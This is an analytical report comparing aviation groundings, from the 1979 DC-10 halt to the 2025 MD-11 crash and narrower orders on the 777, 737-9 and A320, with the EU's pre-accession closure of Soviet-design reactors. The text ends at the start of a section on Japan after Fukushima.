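The Europeans thought better inspection and maintenance would be enough. Authorities and airlines drew up a joint programme in mid-June, and officials from 14 countries approved it in Zurich on June 18, with FAA staff observing. The next day Britain's Civil Aviation Authority made the programme compulsory and let British DC-10s fly again. The FAA had just confirmed to the British that the engine and pylon assembly was its only area of concern. But Bond, the FAA's administrator, was waiting for his teams to establish whether the DC-10 met the certification rules.

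European operators were also losing money, and on June 12 the European Civil Aviation Conference called the continued US grounding "irresponsible and frivolous", Kraus reports. The NTSB's later finding on maintenance supports the European view of the pylon. Its finding on the slats, however, supports the FAA's decision to keep looking, because better pylon maintenance would make losing an engine less likely but no easier to survive.

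### What the appeals court held

The FAA would not let European DC-10s land in the United States while American DC-10s were grounded. British Caledonian, Lufthansa, Swissair and Balair, a Swiss charter airline, challenged the ban, and in 1981 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for them. The FAA had lifted the ban two years earlier, but the court heard the case because the FAA could impose such a ban again. Judge Robb observed that it is not so unusual for authorities to be unsure at first what caused a crash.

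The court based its decision on the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international aviation. Under Article 33, each member state must accept an airworthiness certificate from the country where an aircraft is registered, provided that country's requirements meet the international minimum. US law required the FAA to act consistently with such treaties. Bond had never alleged that the Europeans' requirements fell below that minimum, so the court held that he had to accept their certificates.

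The government's first main argument relied on Article 9, which lets a state close its airspace in an emergency. The court read it as a power to keep out all aircraft because of conditions on the ground, not a particular type whose design the state distrusts. The second argument was that the foreign certificates had lost their basis when the FAA suspended the US type certificate. The court left the general question open but rejected the argument in this case because nothing showed that the Europeans had relied on the US certificate, and the British had asked for extra evidence on metal fatigue and on whether the structure would hold if one part failed.

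A US regulator that wants to bar a foreign-registered aircraft over its airworthiness therefore has to openly question the other government's standards. Robb acknowledged that this was diplomatically awkward but wrote that the government "must grasp that nettle". The FAA barred foreign aircraft again when it grounded the 737 MAX in 2019, but there was much less to dispute because so many countries had already stopped the MAX.

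### The Louisville crash and the wider order

On November 4, 2025, UPS Flight 2976, an MD-11 freighter bound for Honolulu, lost its left engine and pylon just after its nose lifted on takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. It climbed no more than about 30 feet, struck a warehouse roof and crashed. All three crew members and 12 people on the ground died, one of them 51 days later.

UPS grounded its MD-11s on November 7 on Boeing's advice, according to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. Boeing had merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997 and was now responsible for the design. On November 8, the FAA issued an emergency directive prohibiting flight until airlines had inspected and corrected each aircraft using an FAA-approved method. In 1979, airlines had finished the first inspections in a day or so because McDonnell Douglas had already told them what to look for. In 2025, Boeing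 still had to work out the method, so the halt lasted six months.

On November 14 the FAA added two MD-10 models and seven DC-10 models. It gave its engineering reason in one sentence, saying the pylon structure was "similar in design". The FAA did not mention any crack or failure in the older aircraft, and it described the directive as an interim measure.

The extension affected far fewer aircraft in practice than the FAA's count of 167, which included every aircraft of the affected types on the US register, whether or not it was still flying. Ryan's *FAA Expands MD-11 Grounding to DC-10 and MD-10* used flight-tracking data and found that the wider order would affect eight US aircraft in practice.

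### Warnings before the crash

Investigators found that metal fatigue had weakened the pylon's rear mount. Both lugs (metal loops) that hold the mount's spherical bearing had broken. The bearing's outer ring had split in two, with fatigue cracks around its whole circumference. The cracks had started at a groove that was part of the bearing's design.

In February 2011, Boeing told operators that the same kind of bearing had split four times, on three aircraft, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*. Boeing's review concluded that this "would not result in a safety of flight condition". Boeing recommended replacing worn bearings with a new version without the groove, but still allowed airlines to fit the grooved one.

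That assessment was wrong. At an NTSB hearing in May 2026, officials from Boeing and the FAA acknowledged that they had not realised a failed bearing could lead the lugs to break, according to ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026). Boeing had put a more detailed bearing check in its maintenance manual but not in the FAA-approved maintenance schedule, where it would have been compulsory. UPS never required the check and said it had relied on Boeing's view that safety was not at stake.

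After receiving reports of seven bearing defects, Boeing also persuaded the FAA to extend the interval between major inspections from 19,900 flights to 29,260. The aircraft that crashed had made 21,043 flights, and the NTSB says its special inspection of the lugs was due at 29,200. If these are the same inspection, as the figures suggest, the old interval would have required it about 1,100 flights before the crash. Mechanics might still have missed the damage, because the bearing is hard to examine without removing the engine.

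Warnings came before both accidents but failed in different ways. Continental did not tell the FAA what its mechanics had heard in 1978 and 1979, so the agency had nothing to assess. Boeing told airlines about the bearing defect but described it as harmless. In a July 2026 Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB and FAA investigator, said that Boeing, UPS, the FAA and UPS's maintenance contractor all had some part in missing the danger. According to the same story, the NTSB's final report might not appear until late 2026 or early 2027. The NTSB had not issued it by early December 2026.

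### Two airlines, two decisions

FedEx owned 34 MD-11s and was flying 25 of them when the grounding began. It lost about 4 per cent of its global cargo capacity just before Christmas, its busiest season, according to FlightGlobal (2025). The company moved freight to trucks and other aircraft, postponed some maintenance as the rules allowed, and paid other carriers to fly the rest. The grounding cost FedEx $25 million in November, and the company prepared for a total of $175 million.

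UPS retired its MD-11s in January 2026 without waiting for a repair, according to AirlineGeeks' *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Flights* (2026). Morgan McGarvey, the congressman for Louisville, said that UPS had acted out of concern for safety, while Voice7 News (2026) describes the retirement as part of a wider fleet modernisation. In an April letter, McGarvey (2026) asked the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently. He pointed out that accidents had destroyed at least ten of the aircraft since 1990, and that it had the worst rate of such losses among wide-body jets still flying in the United States. He objected to the aircraft's whole record, including its instability on landing, so a new pylon bearing would not resolve his objection.

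The FAA limited its conditions for ending the halt to the hazard that had prompted it. In May 2026 it approved Boeing's protocol for returning the MD-11 to service, provided that airlines first replaced a structural part, according to FreightWaves' *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*. The trade site Flying411 identifies the part as the spherical bearing in the rear mount of each wing pylon. AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations* reports that FedEx flew its first two repaired aircraft commercially on May 10, nine days before the NTSB hearing opened. It also reports that FedEx plans to keep the MD-11 until 2032.

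### Was similar design a good guide?

The two accidents looked alike, and both breaks occurred at the rear mount of the pylon, but the causes were different. In the 1979 Chicago crash, a forklift had cracked a flange on the mount. NTSB investigators found no sign of deformation or earlier cracking in the same area of the UPS aircraft's flange. Anyone who assumed in November 2025 that the 1979 failure had recurred would have looked for the wrong kind of damage, though in roughly the right place.

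The bearing now provides a more exact test of whether the FAA was right to ground the DC-10 and MD-10 too. The FAA was right if those models have the grooved bearing in a mount that carries similar loads, because they then share the hazard. If their bearings are different, the general similarity of the pylons is much weaker evidence of risk. The best way to check is to inspect the older aircraft, particularly any that have the grooved bearing and have made many flights.

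The directive required all the models to be inspected and corrected by an approved method before they could return to service. But the FAA's statement in May referred only to returning "MD-11 airplanes" to service, so it does not show that the older models were cleared at the same time or on the same terms.

On November 14, ten days after the crash, investigators did not yet know how the mount had failed, so the FAA could not have applied the bearing test. But it knew that a pylon had come off without warning, that the DC-10 had a similar pylon, and that few DC-10s were still flying. Ruling out another such failure was worth the small disruption of grounding about eight more aircraft. The same reasoning would have been harder to accept if hundreds of DC-10s had still been carrying passengers.

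## Groundings limited to one engine, part or variant

Regulators could not ground only some configurations of the 737 MAX, because every aircraft had the faulty software. To limit a grounding to one configuration, a regulator needs a part it can identify, records of which aircraft have that part, and good reason to think the fault lies there. Four groundings since 2013 met these conditions to different degrees.

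| Case | What regulators stopped | Aircraft worldwide | What ended the halt | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787, 2013 | Every 787-8, because all had the suspect battery | About 50 | New batteries and chargers, inside sealed enclosures | Three months |
| Boeing 777, 2021 | 777s with one Pratt & Whitney engine family | 128, of which 59 were already in storage | Blade inspections and changes to the engine housing | Fifteen months |
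| Boeing 737-9, 2024 | 737-9s with a mid-cabin door plug | 171 of 215 | Inspection and repair of the plug | Three weeks |
| Airbus A320 family, 2025 | Aircraft with one version of a flight-control computer | About 6,000 | An older software version or a replacement computer | A few days for most |

### One engine family on the Boeing 777

On February 20, 2021, a United Airlines 777 with 239 people on board was climbing away from Denver when a fan blade in its right engine broke off. The engine caught fire, and pieces of its housing fell on a suburb. The crew landed the plane, and nobody was hurt.

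The engine was a Pratt & Whitney PW4000, one of three makes that airlines could choose for the 777. The FAA said its hollow fan blades were "unique to this model of engine, used solely on Boeing 777 airplanes", according to FlightGlobal. 777s with General Electric or Rolls-Royce engines did not have these blades, so the affected aircraft were easy to identify. Boeing recommended suspending the 69 in service and the 59 in storage, Fortune (2021) reports. On February 23 the FAA (2021) ordered US airlines to scan the blades for internal cracks before flying these aircraft again.

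The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* traced the failure to a fatigue crack that started inside the blade. Technicians had scanned the same blade in 2016 and seen faint signs that probably came from the crack, but they attributed them to camera noise or loose dirt. Reviewers who re-examined the images after a similar blade failed in 2018 also saw nothing wrong. The rules required a scan only every 6,500 flights, and this blade broke after 2,979. Inspections after the accident found nine more cracked blades across the fleet, according to FlightGlobal, which is good evidence that the halt was necessary.

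An engine should be able to lose a blade without shedding its housing, and Boeing had run certification tests to show this. But the test engine had an aluminium inlet, whereas the United aircraft's was largely carbon fibre and could not absorb the impact in the same way. A valve that should have cut off hydraulic fluid to the burning engine also failed to close.

The FAA therefore kept its restrictions limited to the same engines but required more work on them. *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Division Turbofan Engines* (FAA, 2022) listed seven engine models and eight blade part numbers, covering 108 engines on US aircraft. It added ultrasonic inspections, some as often as every 275 flights, and required the older kind of scan every 1,000 flights. According to the FAA, separate directives made airlines fit debris shields and strengthen the engine inlet. FAA staff also found the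 hydraulic valve unsafe enough to need a test within the ten days before each flight. United received final clearance on May 16, 2022 (Singh and Shepardson, 2022). Goldstein's *FAA Clears Return To Service For 52 United 777-200s* says the halt lasted fifteen months, five times as long as the halt on the entire 787 fleet.

The FAA also explained why a fault in a small group of aircraft can justify stopping them. It estimates the total risk over the fleet's remaining life, but it separately examines the most dangerous flights it reasonably expects to happen. Excessive risk on those flights is unacceptable even if the total is low. Without the second test, an agency could average the risk from one bad engine over hundreds of sound aircraft and conclude that it didn't need to act.

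The FAA could have acted on the blades sooner. The Denver failure was the fourth of its kind in service, and the third had happened in Japan two months earlier. An FAA review board discussed more frequent inspections after the Japan failure, but only days before the Denver flight, according to ABC 17 News' *FAA met to discuss more frequent engine inspections days before Denver incident*.

### The door plug on the Boeing 737-9

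On January 5, 2024, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an exit opening that planes with fewer seats do not need. The next day, the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51* (2024) barred 737-9s with a door plug from flying until airlines had inspected them and corrected any faults. The directive covered 171 of the 215 planes of that model worldwide, according to FlightGlobal.

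The NTSB later found that Boeing's factory workers had opened this door plug to allow a repair to nearby rivets, then closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. Boeing could not produce a record of the removal. Because the plug's design had not failed, the aircraft at risk were those whose plugs workers had opened and not properly refastened, and nobody had a list of them. The FAA therefore had to ground every aircraft with a door plug, which were easy to identify, and have airlines inspect them.

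Alaska first tried to narrow the halt using its own records. Of its 65 aircraft, 18 had recently had thorough plug inspections during heavy maintenance, and Alaska returned them to service on January 6, according to a Flightradar24 timeline. It withdrew them again after the FAA told it they might need more work. The FAA had not yet approved a way to comply. Its *Approval of a Method of Compliance (MOC) to Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51* responds to a letter Boeing wrote on January 8, two days after the halt began. The FAA approved a final procedure on January 24, and Alaska resumed 737-9 flights two days later.

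The grounding did not cover an older model, the 737-900ER, which has the same plug design. The FAA had collected data on "related airplanes to scope the applicability of any action", and it recommended but did not require that airlines inspect the older plugs. Some airlines had already found problems with the bolts, according to Airways. Those findings make the distinction between the two models look weaker, although the 900ER had been in service since 2007 without losing a plug. Asking airlines to inspect the 900ER while it kept flying was a reasonable compromise.

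Inspecting 171 plugs could show whether they were secure, but not whether the next aircraft Boeing built would be sound. On the day it approved the inspections, the FAA also refused to let Boeing increase MAX production, limiting output to 38 aircraft a month. The limit applied to all MAX models, with or without a plug, and stayed at 38 until the FAA raised it to 42 in October 2025. The halt on one part led to a restriction on the manufacturer because the evidence pointed to problems with how Boeing worked as well as with the part.

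### One software version on the Airbus A320

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air pitched down without a command from its pilots. It lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of accident records. Airbus suspected the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps move the aircraft's control surfaces. The aircraft had a recent version of the ELAC, called L104.

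On November 28 Airbus told airlines to go back to the previous version, L103+, and EASA and the FAA made this compulsory the same day. Affected aircraft could not carry passengers until airlines had made the change. Airbus (2025) announced that around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed the work by December 1.

The halt was short because airlines could tell which computer each aircraft had and already had a replacement for it. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) applies to 2,007 US aircraft, but only about 550 of them needed the change. It forbids airlines to install the suspect version on the others. The FAA estimated three hours of labour per aircraft, costing $255, but had no figure for parts.

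Even so, Airbus had to revise its instructions twice to clarify which configurations they covered, first on the day it issued them and again the next day. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July, clarified the definition of an affected computer and let airlines install other versions besides L103+.

Investigators have not established the cause. Airbus ran tests on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out every scenario except one, in which a high-energy particle had flipped a bit in the computer's data. Airbus blamed "intense solar radiation". But a cosmic ray is more likely because there was no burst of solar particles that day, according to *Single Event Upset*, an article by SIDC, Belgium's space-weather centre. In July, EASA still described the computer as only a "possible contributing factor".

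Aircraft computers normally guard against errors by running the same calculation on several channels and comparing the results. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), an engineer who has written safety-critical aircraft software, suspects that the L104 update added a function that the other channels did not check. If the update did introduce this weakness, going back to L103+ would remove it, whichever kind of particle caused the fault, but if the weakness was older, going back would have done little good.

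It took 29 days to trace the problem to one version of one computer, and the whole fleet kept flying meanwhile. On November 11 a solar storm raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level, SIDC reports, while thousands of A320s still had the suspect version. Regulators could wait longer than they had with the MD-11 because the JetBlue aircraft had barely lost height. But they didn't yet know that a worse movement could break the aircraft apart, the hazard EASA later cited.

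### The 787 battery and return without a known cause

Two lithium-ion batteries failed on Boeing 787s within ten days in January 2013. One caught fire on a parked Japan Airlines aircraft in Boston, and the other forced an All Nippon Airways flight to make an emergency landing in Japan. Every 787 had these batteries, so no configuration was unaffected. The FAA grounded all 787-8s, then the only version flying. Before an aircraft could return, its operator had to show that "the batteries are safe", according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA regulators ground all Boeing 787 Dreamliners* (2013).

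A columnist for the trade publication AIN agreed with grounding the 787 but objected to the FAA's use of an airworthiness directive. The order named no inspection or repair and only required changes by a method the FAA would approve. The columnist thought the FAA should have acted against the type certificate instead. The directive's vagueness left Boeing free to propose a solution, but it also left airlines with no idea when they could fly the aircraft.

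Boeing's solution did not depend on finding the cause of the Boston fire. In April the FAA replaced the first order with one that required enclosures around the batteries. Airlines also had to install new batteries and chargers, and the 787 began returning to service while investigators were still looking for the cause, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. CAPA, an aviation research firm, says the changes were meant to make a battery cell less likely to fail and a failure less likely to spread to neighbouring cells, and to contain the heat, smoke and flammable liquid if a cell did fail.

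Because the fix relied on containment, Boeing had to show only that the aircraft would survive the worst that a failing battery could do, which was easier than proving why a cell had failed. The NTSB eventually concluded that a short circuit inside one cell had started the Boston fire, but it could not establish what had caused the short circuit. In January 2014 a cell failed on another Japan Airlines 787, on the ground in Tokyo, and the new enclosure contained the damage, which supported the FAA's judgment that the aircraft could tolerate a battery failure.

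Containment works only if engineers know the worst case and test the same protection that the aircraft will carry. A battery is a good candidate because it holds a limited amount of energy and fits in a box. The 777's engine housing was supposed to contain a failure but did not, because Boeing had tested a different inlet. MCAS was a poor candidate because the danger came from its commands to the tail, which controlled the whole aircraft.

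### When the first boundary is too narrow

An order based on early evidence can leave out units with the same defect. On March 18, 2020, a turbine disk broke apart in a V2500 engine on an Airbus A321, and debris pierced the engine's cover. Three days later, the FAA ordered airlines to remove certain first-stage disks. According to a later FAA directive, Pratt & Whitney then finished analyzing the cause and identified "a different population" of disks with the same unsafe condition, including some from the second stage.

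The company's newer geared turbofan engines, which power many A320neo jets, had a larger problem of this kind. In July 2023 its parent company, RTX, disclosed that contaminated metal powder could make some engine disks crack early. It asked airlines to remove about 200 engines for inspection by mid-September and about 1,000 more over the following year. In September it added 600 to 700 engine removals through 2026 and predicted that an average of about 350 aircraft would be grounded from 2024 to 2026.

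It was hard to tell which engines were affected because Pratt & Whitney had used the contaminated powder for several years and in more than one component. Part numbers were enough to find the 777's fan blades, but for these engines the company needed to know when it had made each part and from what material. That information would not have helped identify 737-9s with missing bolts, because the defect came from a job that nobody had recorded.

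Starting with a narrow grounding and widening it later was still defensible for the geared turbofan. Cracks in a disk grow with use, so airlines could remove the most heavily used engines first and keep flying newer ones until they reached a set number of flights. A twin-engine jet that loses one engine can usually land on the other, as the United 777 did, though debris from a broken disk can do much worse damage than a lost fan blade. With the MD-11, a second pylon failure would probably have destroyed another aircraft, so the risk was far greater if the FAA made its first grounding too narrow.

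## Closing Soviet-design reactors before joining the European Union

To join the European Union, Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia had to close eight Soviet-designed reactors, which all stopped between 2002 and 2009. The reactors lacked a full containment building, the steel and concrete shell meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident, and their owners had no practical way to add one. The halt had no condition for restarting, unlike the aircraft groundings, where the 787 returned to service once Boeing had enclosed its batteries. It covered every reactor of two designs in the candidate countries, including some whose owners had just spent heavily on improving them.

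### Two designs without full containment

In a 1993 study, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, judged two reactor types, the RBMK and the VVER-440/230, insufficiently safe and impossible to upgrade, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU financial assistance for the decommissioning of nuclear plants* (2011). The RBMK was the type that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, and the VVER-440/230 was the earliest standard version of the Soviet pressurised-water reactor. By 1997 the Commission had added a test of cost, asking in its enlargement plan, Agenda 2000, whether a reactor could reach internationally acceptable standards "at reasonable cost", according to the World Nuclear Association's *Early Soviet Reactors and EU Accession*.

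An RBMK reactor has about 2,000 tonnes of graphite, which sustains the chain reaction, and 1,661 fuel channels cooled by water, which also absorbs neutrons. In the original design, if the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons while the graphite kept the reaction going, so power rose and boiled more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient. The Chernobyl accident also showed that the reactor's shutdown system worked badly.

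After the Chernobyl accident, operators raised the fuel's enrichment from 2 to 2.4 per cent in every RBMK, added 80 to 100 absorbing rods and installed a faster shutdown system. These changes brought the void effect below the threshold for a sudden runaway reaction, according to WENRA's *Nuclear safety in EU candidate countries* (2000), a joint assessment by the heads of Western Europe's nuclear regulators. International reviewers still wanted every RBMK to have another, fully independent shutdown system.

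Containment was harder to improve. The cavity around an RBMK core can withstand serious damage to only a few of the core's channels. Newer RBMKs, such as the two at Ignalina in Lithuania, have leak-tight compartments around much of the cooling circuit, but the steam drums and upper pipes are outside them. If one of those pipes broke, operators might be unable to isolate the leak.

The VVER-440/230's designers assumed that its largest cooling pipes, 500 mm across, would never break, and sized the emergency cooling for a leak equivalent to a 32 mm hole. The rooms around the reactor were far from airtight and could not withstand much pressure. Backup systems stood close together, so a single fire or flood could disable several of them.

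The design also has strengths. It holds more than twice as much coolant per megawatt as any Western reactor, which gives operators more time to respond. Fires at Greifswald in East Germany in 1975 and in Armenia in 1982 disabled all the key safety functions for hours, yet neither plant released any radioactivity.

### How closure became a condition of membership

The EU had no power to order a country to close a reactor. Each country regulated its own plants, and the Council of the European Union's *Peer review status report on nuclear safety in the context of enlargement* (2002) confirmed that enlargement would not change this. But existing members had to approve each new member, so they could demand commitments from candidates that they could not impose on each other.

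WENRA issued a first version of its assessment in March 1999, but it lacked enough direct information to judge some of the plants. In November 1999, Bulgaria signed an understanding with the Commission on closing reactors. Lithuania and Slovakia had also announced closures by October 2000, when WENRA published its full assessment. The main political decisions therefore came before the regulators had finished their work.

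The accession treaties made the closure dates binding. The European Union's *Protokoll Nr. 4 über das Kernkraftwerk Ignalina in Litauen* (2003), the German text of Lithuania's protocol, required Lithuania to close Ignalina 1 before 2005 and Ignalina 2 by 2009. In return, the EU promised to keep helping to pay for decommissioning. Slovakia had a similar protocol for the two reactors of its Bohunice V1 plant, which came with an initial €90 million, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (Euratom) No 549/2007* (2007). The EU paid €210 million for Kozloduy, Bulgaria's only nuclear plant, for 2007 to 2009, according to a statement in the Oireachtas (2010), Ireland's parliament.

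The totals grew much larger, as the European Court of Auditors' *EU nuclear decommissioning assistance programmes in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia* (2016) shows. The table combines that report's aid figures with the closure dates in the auditors' 2011 report.

| Reactors | Design | End of design life | Closed | EU aid, 1999 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignalina 1 and 2 | RBMK-1500 | 2013, 2017 | 2004, 2009 | €1,818 million |
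| Kozloduy 1 to 4 | VVER-440/230 | 2004, 2005, 2011, 2011 | 2002, 2002, 2006, 2006 | €1,143 million |
| Bohunice V1, units 1 and 2 | VVER-440/230 | 2008, 2010 | 2006, 2008 | €849 million |

By these dates the eight reactors lost about 36 years of operation between them, 17 of them at Ignalina and only four at Bohunice.

The timetable was a compromise between safety and what each country could bear. In 2002 the Council's experts repeated that it was "not technically realistic" to bring Ignalina up to the level the EU expected. They thought the plant could keep the risk of an accident low for a while but would contain a severe one poorly. They nonetheless accepted that unit 2 could run until 2009, whereas aviation regulators do not usually give an aircraft they consider unsafe seven more years in service. An extra shutdown system helped to justify the 2009 date, and the experts worried that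 Lithuania was late in fitting it.

### Why the later Soviet reactors kept running

A reactor did not have to close merely because its design was Soviet. Finland, already an EU member, had run two VVER-440s since 1977, after requiring the Soviet supplier to meet Finnish rules based on American ones. Western companies supplied the reactors' control and protection systems.

The next standard version, the VVER-440/213, could cope with a complete break of the largest cooling pipe. Most of its safety systems had three parts, any one of which was enough. It also had a bubbler condenser, which limits pressure in the building by passing steam from a broken pipe through water to condense it. WENRA concluded that Hungary's Paks plant, the Czech Republic's Dukovany and Slovakia's Mochovce and Bohunice V2 were as safe as Western reactors of the same age or would be after planned work. The Council's experts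 asked all three countries to finish verifying that the condensers would work in every accident the plants were designed to withstand.

Kozloduy 5 and 6 were larger VVER-1000s, whose main safety features resembled those of Western reactors from the 1970s. Bulgaria kept them and began a programme of 212 improvements. The Czech Republic's Temelin plant had the same basic design but faced more political opposition. Austria, which has no nuclear power, was likely to veto Czech membership if Temelin started up, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Temelin began producing power in December 2000, and the Czech Republic joined the EU in 2004.

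Temelin is good evidence that a reactor's design affected whether it had to close. A member state wanted the plant closed and had a veto, but the regulators had found that its remaining problems could be solved. The candidate countries had to close every RBMK and VVER-440/230, but no reactors of other types.

### Had upgrades made some of the closures unnecessary?

Treating each design as a class meant ignoring differences between plants. At Bohunice V1, a major upgrade was almost complete in 2000. WENRA's one remaining concern was whether the building could cope with a break in the largest pipes. It thought that if Slovakia resolved this, the plant should be as safe as Western reactors of its age. Kozloduy 1 to 4 had the same basic design, but WENRA judged that their safety had not reached an acceptable level. Work there was at least three years behind Bohunice's and short of money. Both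 plants still had to close, although the cost test was by then a weak reason to close Bohunice, because Slovakia had already paid for most of the upgrade.

Kozloduy 3 and 4 were also hard to classify. They were newer than units 1 and 2 and already had some features of the VVER-440/213, including three-way backups and better separation between safety systems. Bulgaria spent $311 million on modernising Kozloduy's older reactors between 1991 and 2002, according to *Bulgaria Agrees to Decommission Kozloduy Units 3, 4* (2025), a retrospective by the Bulgarian news agency BTA. Bulgaria wanted to keep unit 3 running until 2008 and unit 4 until 2010.

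Nuclear Engineering International reported that in 2002 experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, concluded that every safety issue the agency had raised in 1991 had been addressed at units 3 and 4. The plant's operator quoted the experts as finding the reactors' safety comparable to that of Western units of the same age. WENRA had used the same standard two years earlier.

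That September, Bulgaria offered to accept closure in 2006 if the EU inspected the reactors and took the results into account. After the EU announced a review, Bulgaria agreed to the date, which let it conclude the energy part of its membership talks. By agreeing before the inspectors arrived, it gave up most of its leverage.

The EU mission spent four days at Kozloduy in November 2003. According to the environmental group Bellona (2003), the mission's head, Antonio Madonna, said the plant had met all the EU's safety recommendations. Kozloduy NPP's *Annual Report 2003* adds that the mission saw no need for further monitoring and thought the reactors would have a considerable safety reserve until their new Bulgarian licences expired. Those licences ran for eight and ten years, well past 2006. The World Association of Nuclear Operators had also inspected the two units that June and praised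 the staff as competent.

These findings make a serious case for a later closure, but a less complete one than Bulgaria claimed. The EU's experts had taken the promised closures into account when they judged Bulgaria's plans in 2002, so meeting their recommendations did not prove that the reactors could run much longer. The account of the safety reserve comes from the plant's owner. Kozloduy still had to install equipment to remove hydrogen and filter gases during a severe accident. WENRA had thought it possible to bring a VVER-440/230 up to standard for the accidents that Western reactors were designed to withstand. But after severe core damage, even an upgraded building would not hold in radioactive material as well as a Western containment.

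In *Review of the closure dates for the Kozloduy nuclear power plant units*, two British members of the European Parliament, Chichester and Van Orden (2003), asked the Commission whether a good result from the mission would remove the technical basis for the closure dates. They argued that the 1999 agreement had relied on ten-year-old criteria. The EU kept the 2006 deadline anyway. In a 2005 poll reported by the news site Novinite, 75 per cent of Bulgarians wanted the reactors to stay open, but Bulgaria shut both on December 31, 2006, the day before it joined the EU.

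Reopening the closed reactors would have meant revisiting a treaty. Andris Piebalgs, the EU's energy commissioner, compared raising the matter again to driving the wrong way down a one-way street, according to Agence Europe's *Sofia wants debate about disturbances to Balkan supplies following Kozloduy reactor closure*.

Lithuania had weaker technical grounds for keeping Ignalina. WENRA agreed that Lithuania had dealt satisfactorily with most of the RBMK's general safety problems and that its reactors were among the more advanced of their type. But the gap in containment remained, and no affordable repair would close it. Lithuania's stronger argument was economic. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Ignalina supplied about 80 per cent of the country's electricity at the time of WENRA's first report. In an October 2008 referendum, about nine in ten voters supported running unit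 2 until Lithuania had a replacement, but turnout was just under the required half. Unit 2 closed at the end of 2009.

### The same design in Russia

Fourteen RBMKs were running in October 2000: two at Ignalina, one at Chernobyl and 11 in Russia. Ukraine closed the Chernobyl reactor that December under an agreement with Western governments that included financial aid. Russia modified its RBMKs and kept them running.

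Some of this work helped the reactors run longer. Each channel of an RBMK starts with a gap of about 3 mm between the graphite and the rings around its pressure tube. Radiation gradually closes the gap, and the designers did not allow the reactor to operate once it had closed. By 2000, Russian operators had replaced the tubes at Leningrad 1 and 2 and Kursk 1 and 2, as the designers had originally planned.

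Leningrad 1 ran for 45 years, until December 2018. It belonged to the first generation of RBMKs, which lacked Ignalina's leak-tight compartments and had smaller emergency cooling systems. Ignalina's reactors were newer and had much better safety documentation, but they closed after about 21 and 22 years. If design and condition alone had decided the order of closure, Leningrad 1 would have closed first. Seven Russian RBMKs were still operating in 2025.

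The difference between Russia and the three candidates was largely the EU's bargaining power. The EU gave Russia technical help with nuclear safety too, but Russia was not applying for membership, so the EU could not make entry depend on closure. Russia also had its own reactor designers and fuel industry. The three candidates wanted to join, and they would have had to stay outside the EU if they had refused to close reactors of the designs covered by the rule.

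### Lost power and slow dismantling

Lithuania went from exporting electricity to importing most of what it used. It planned a replacement nuclear plant but never built one. In Bulgaria, Kozloduy's output fell 15 per cent in 2003 from a record the year before, partly because units 1 and 2 had closed. Units 3 and 4 had supplied about 12 per cent of the country's electricity, and BTA reports that coal plants burned more coal to replace it. Bulgaria had also exported power, and after 2006 Albania and Kosovo complained of shortages.

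Critics put Bulgaria's losses from the four closures at more than €8 billion, which seems too high for the operating time lost. The reactors had a combined total of about 15 years left in their design lives, so the estimate implies a loss of more than €500 million for each year a reactor was closed early. A 440-megawatt reactor running 80 per cent of the time produces about 3 million megawatt-hours a year, so each megawatt-hour would have to be worth more than €170, far above European wholesale prices of the time. The estimate makes more sense if the critics assumed that the reactors would have run for decades longer, or counted wider damage to the economy.

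The cost of dismantling is easier to establish, but not all of it resulted from early closure. The three countries would have had to dismantle the reactors eventually, though closing early left them less time to save for it. In 2016 the auditors put the cost for the three plants at €5.7 billion or more, 40 per cent higher than in 2010. Including final disposal of the waste would roughly double that figure. Lithuania was €1.6 billion short. The EU was paying most of the cost in all three countries, and the auditors concluded that its programmes gave them too little incentive to finish on time and at a reasonable cost.

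Ignalina had the longest delays. Its store for spent fuel was ten years late and a waste-treatment plant nine years late, partly because of contract disputes and poor records of how the plant was actually built. Lithuania postponed the planned end of decommissioning from 2029 to 2038. In 2016 Slovakia still expected to finish in 2025, and Bulgaria in 2030.

The Commission had said in 2011 that it did not foresee any further aid after 2020. In 2026 the European Parliament backed another €678 million for Ignalina for 2028 to 2034, according to Diena.lt's *Europos Parlamentas pritarė, kad IAE uždarymui būtų skirta dar 680 mln. eurų* (2026). *Lithuania gears up to dismantle Chornobyl-type reactors* (Jokūbaitis, 2026) reports that no country has yet dismantled an RBMK core and that Lithuania is preparing to be the first. By July 2026, Ignalina 1 had been shut for slightly longer than it had run.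 That month the plant's decommissioning company invited bids to design and carry out the dismantling of both cores, according to World Nuclear News' *Tender launched for dismantling of Ignalina cores* (2026).

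## Japan's reactor shutdown after Fukushima

Japan's whole reactor fleet stopped after the Fukushima Daiichi accident without a decision like the EU's, which named the reactors to be closed and set a date for each. Of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident, 15 were back in commercial operation by August 2026, 21 had closed for good and 18 were still idle.

### What failed at Fukushima Daiichi

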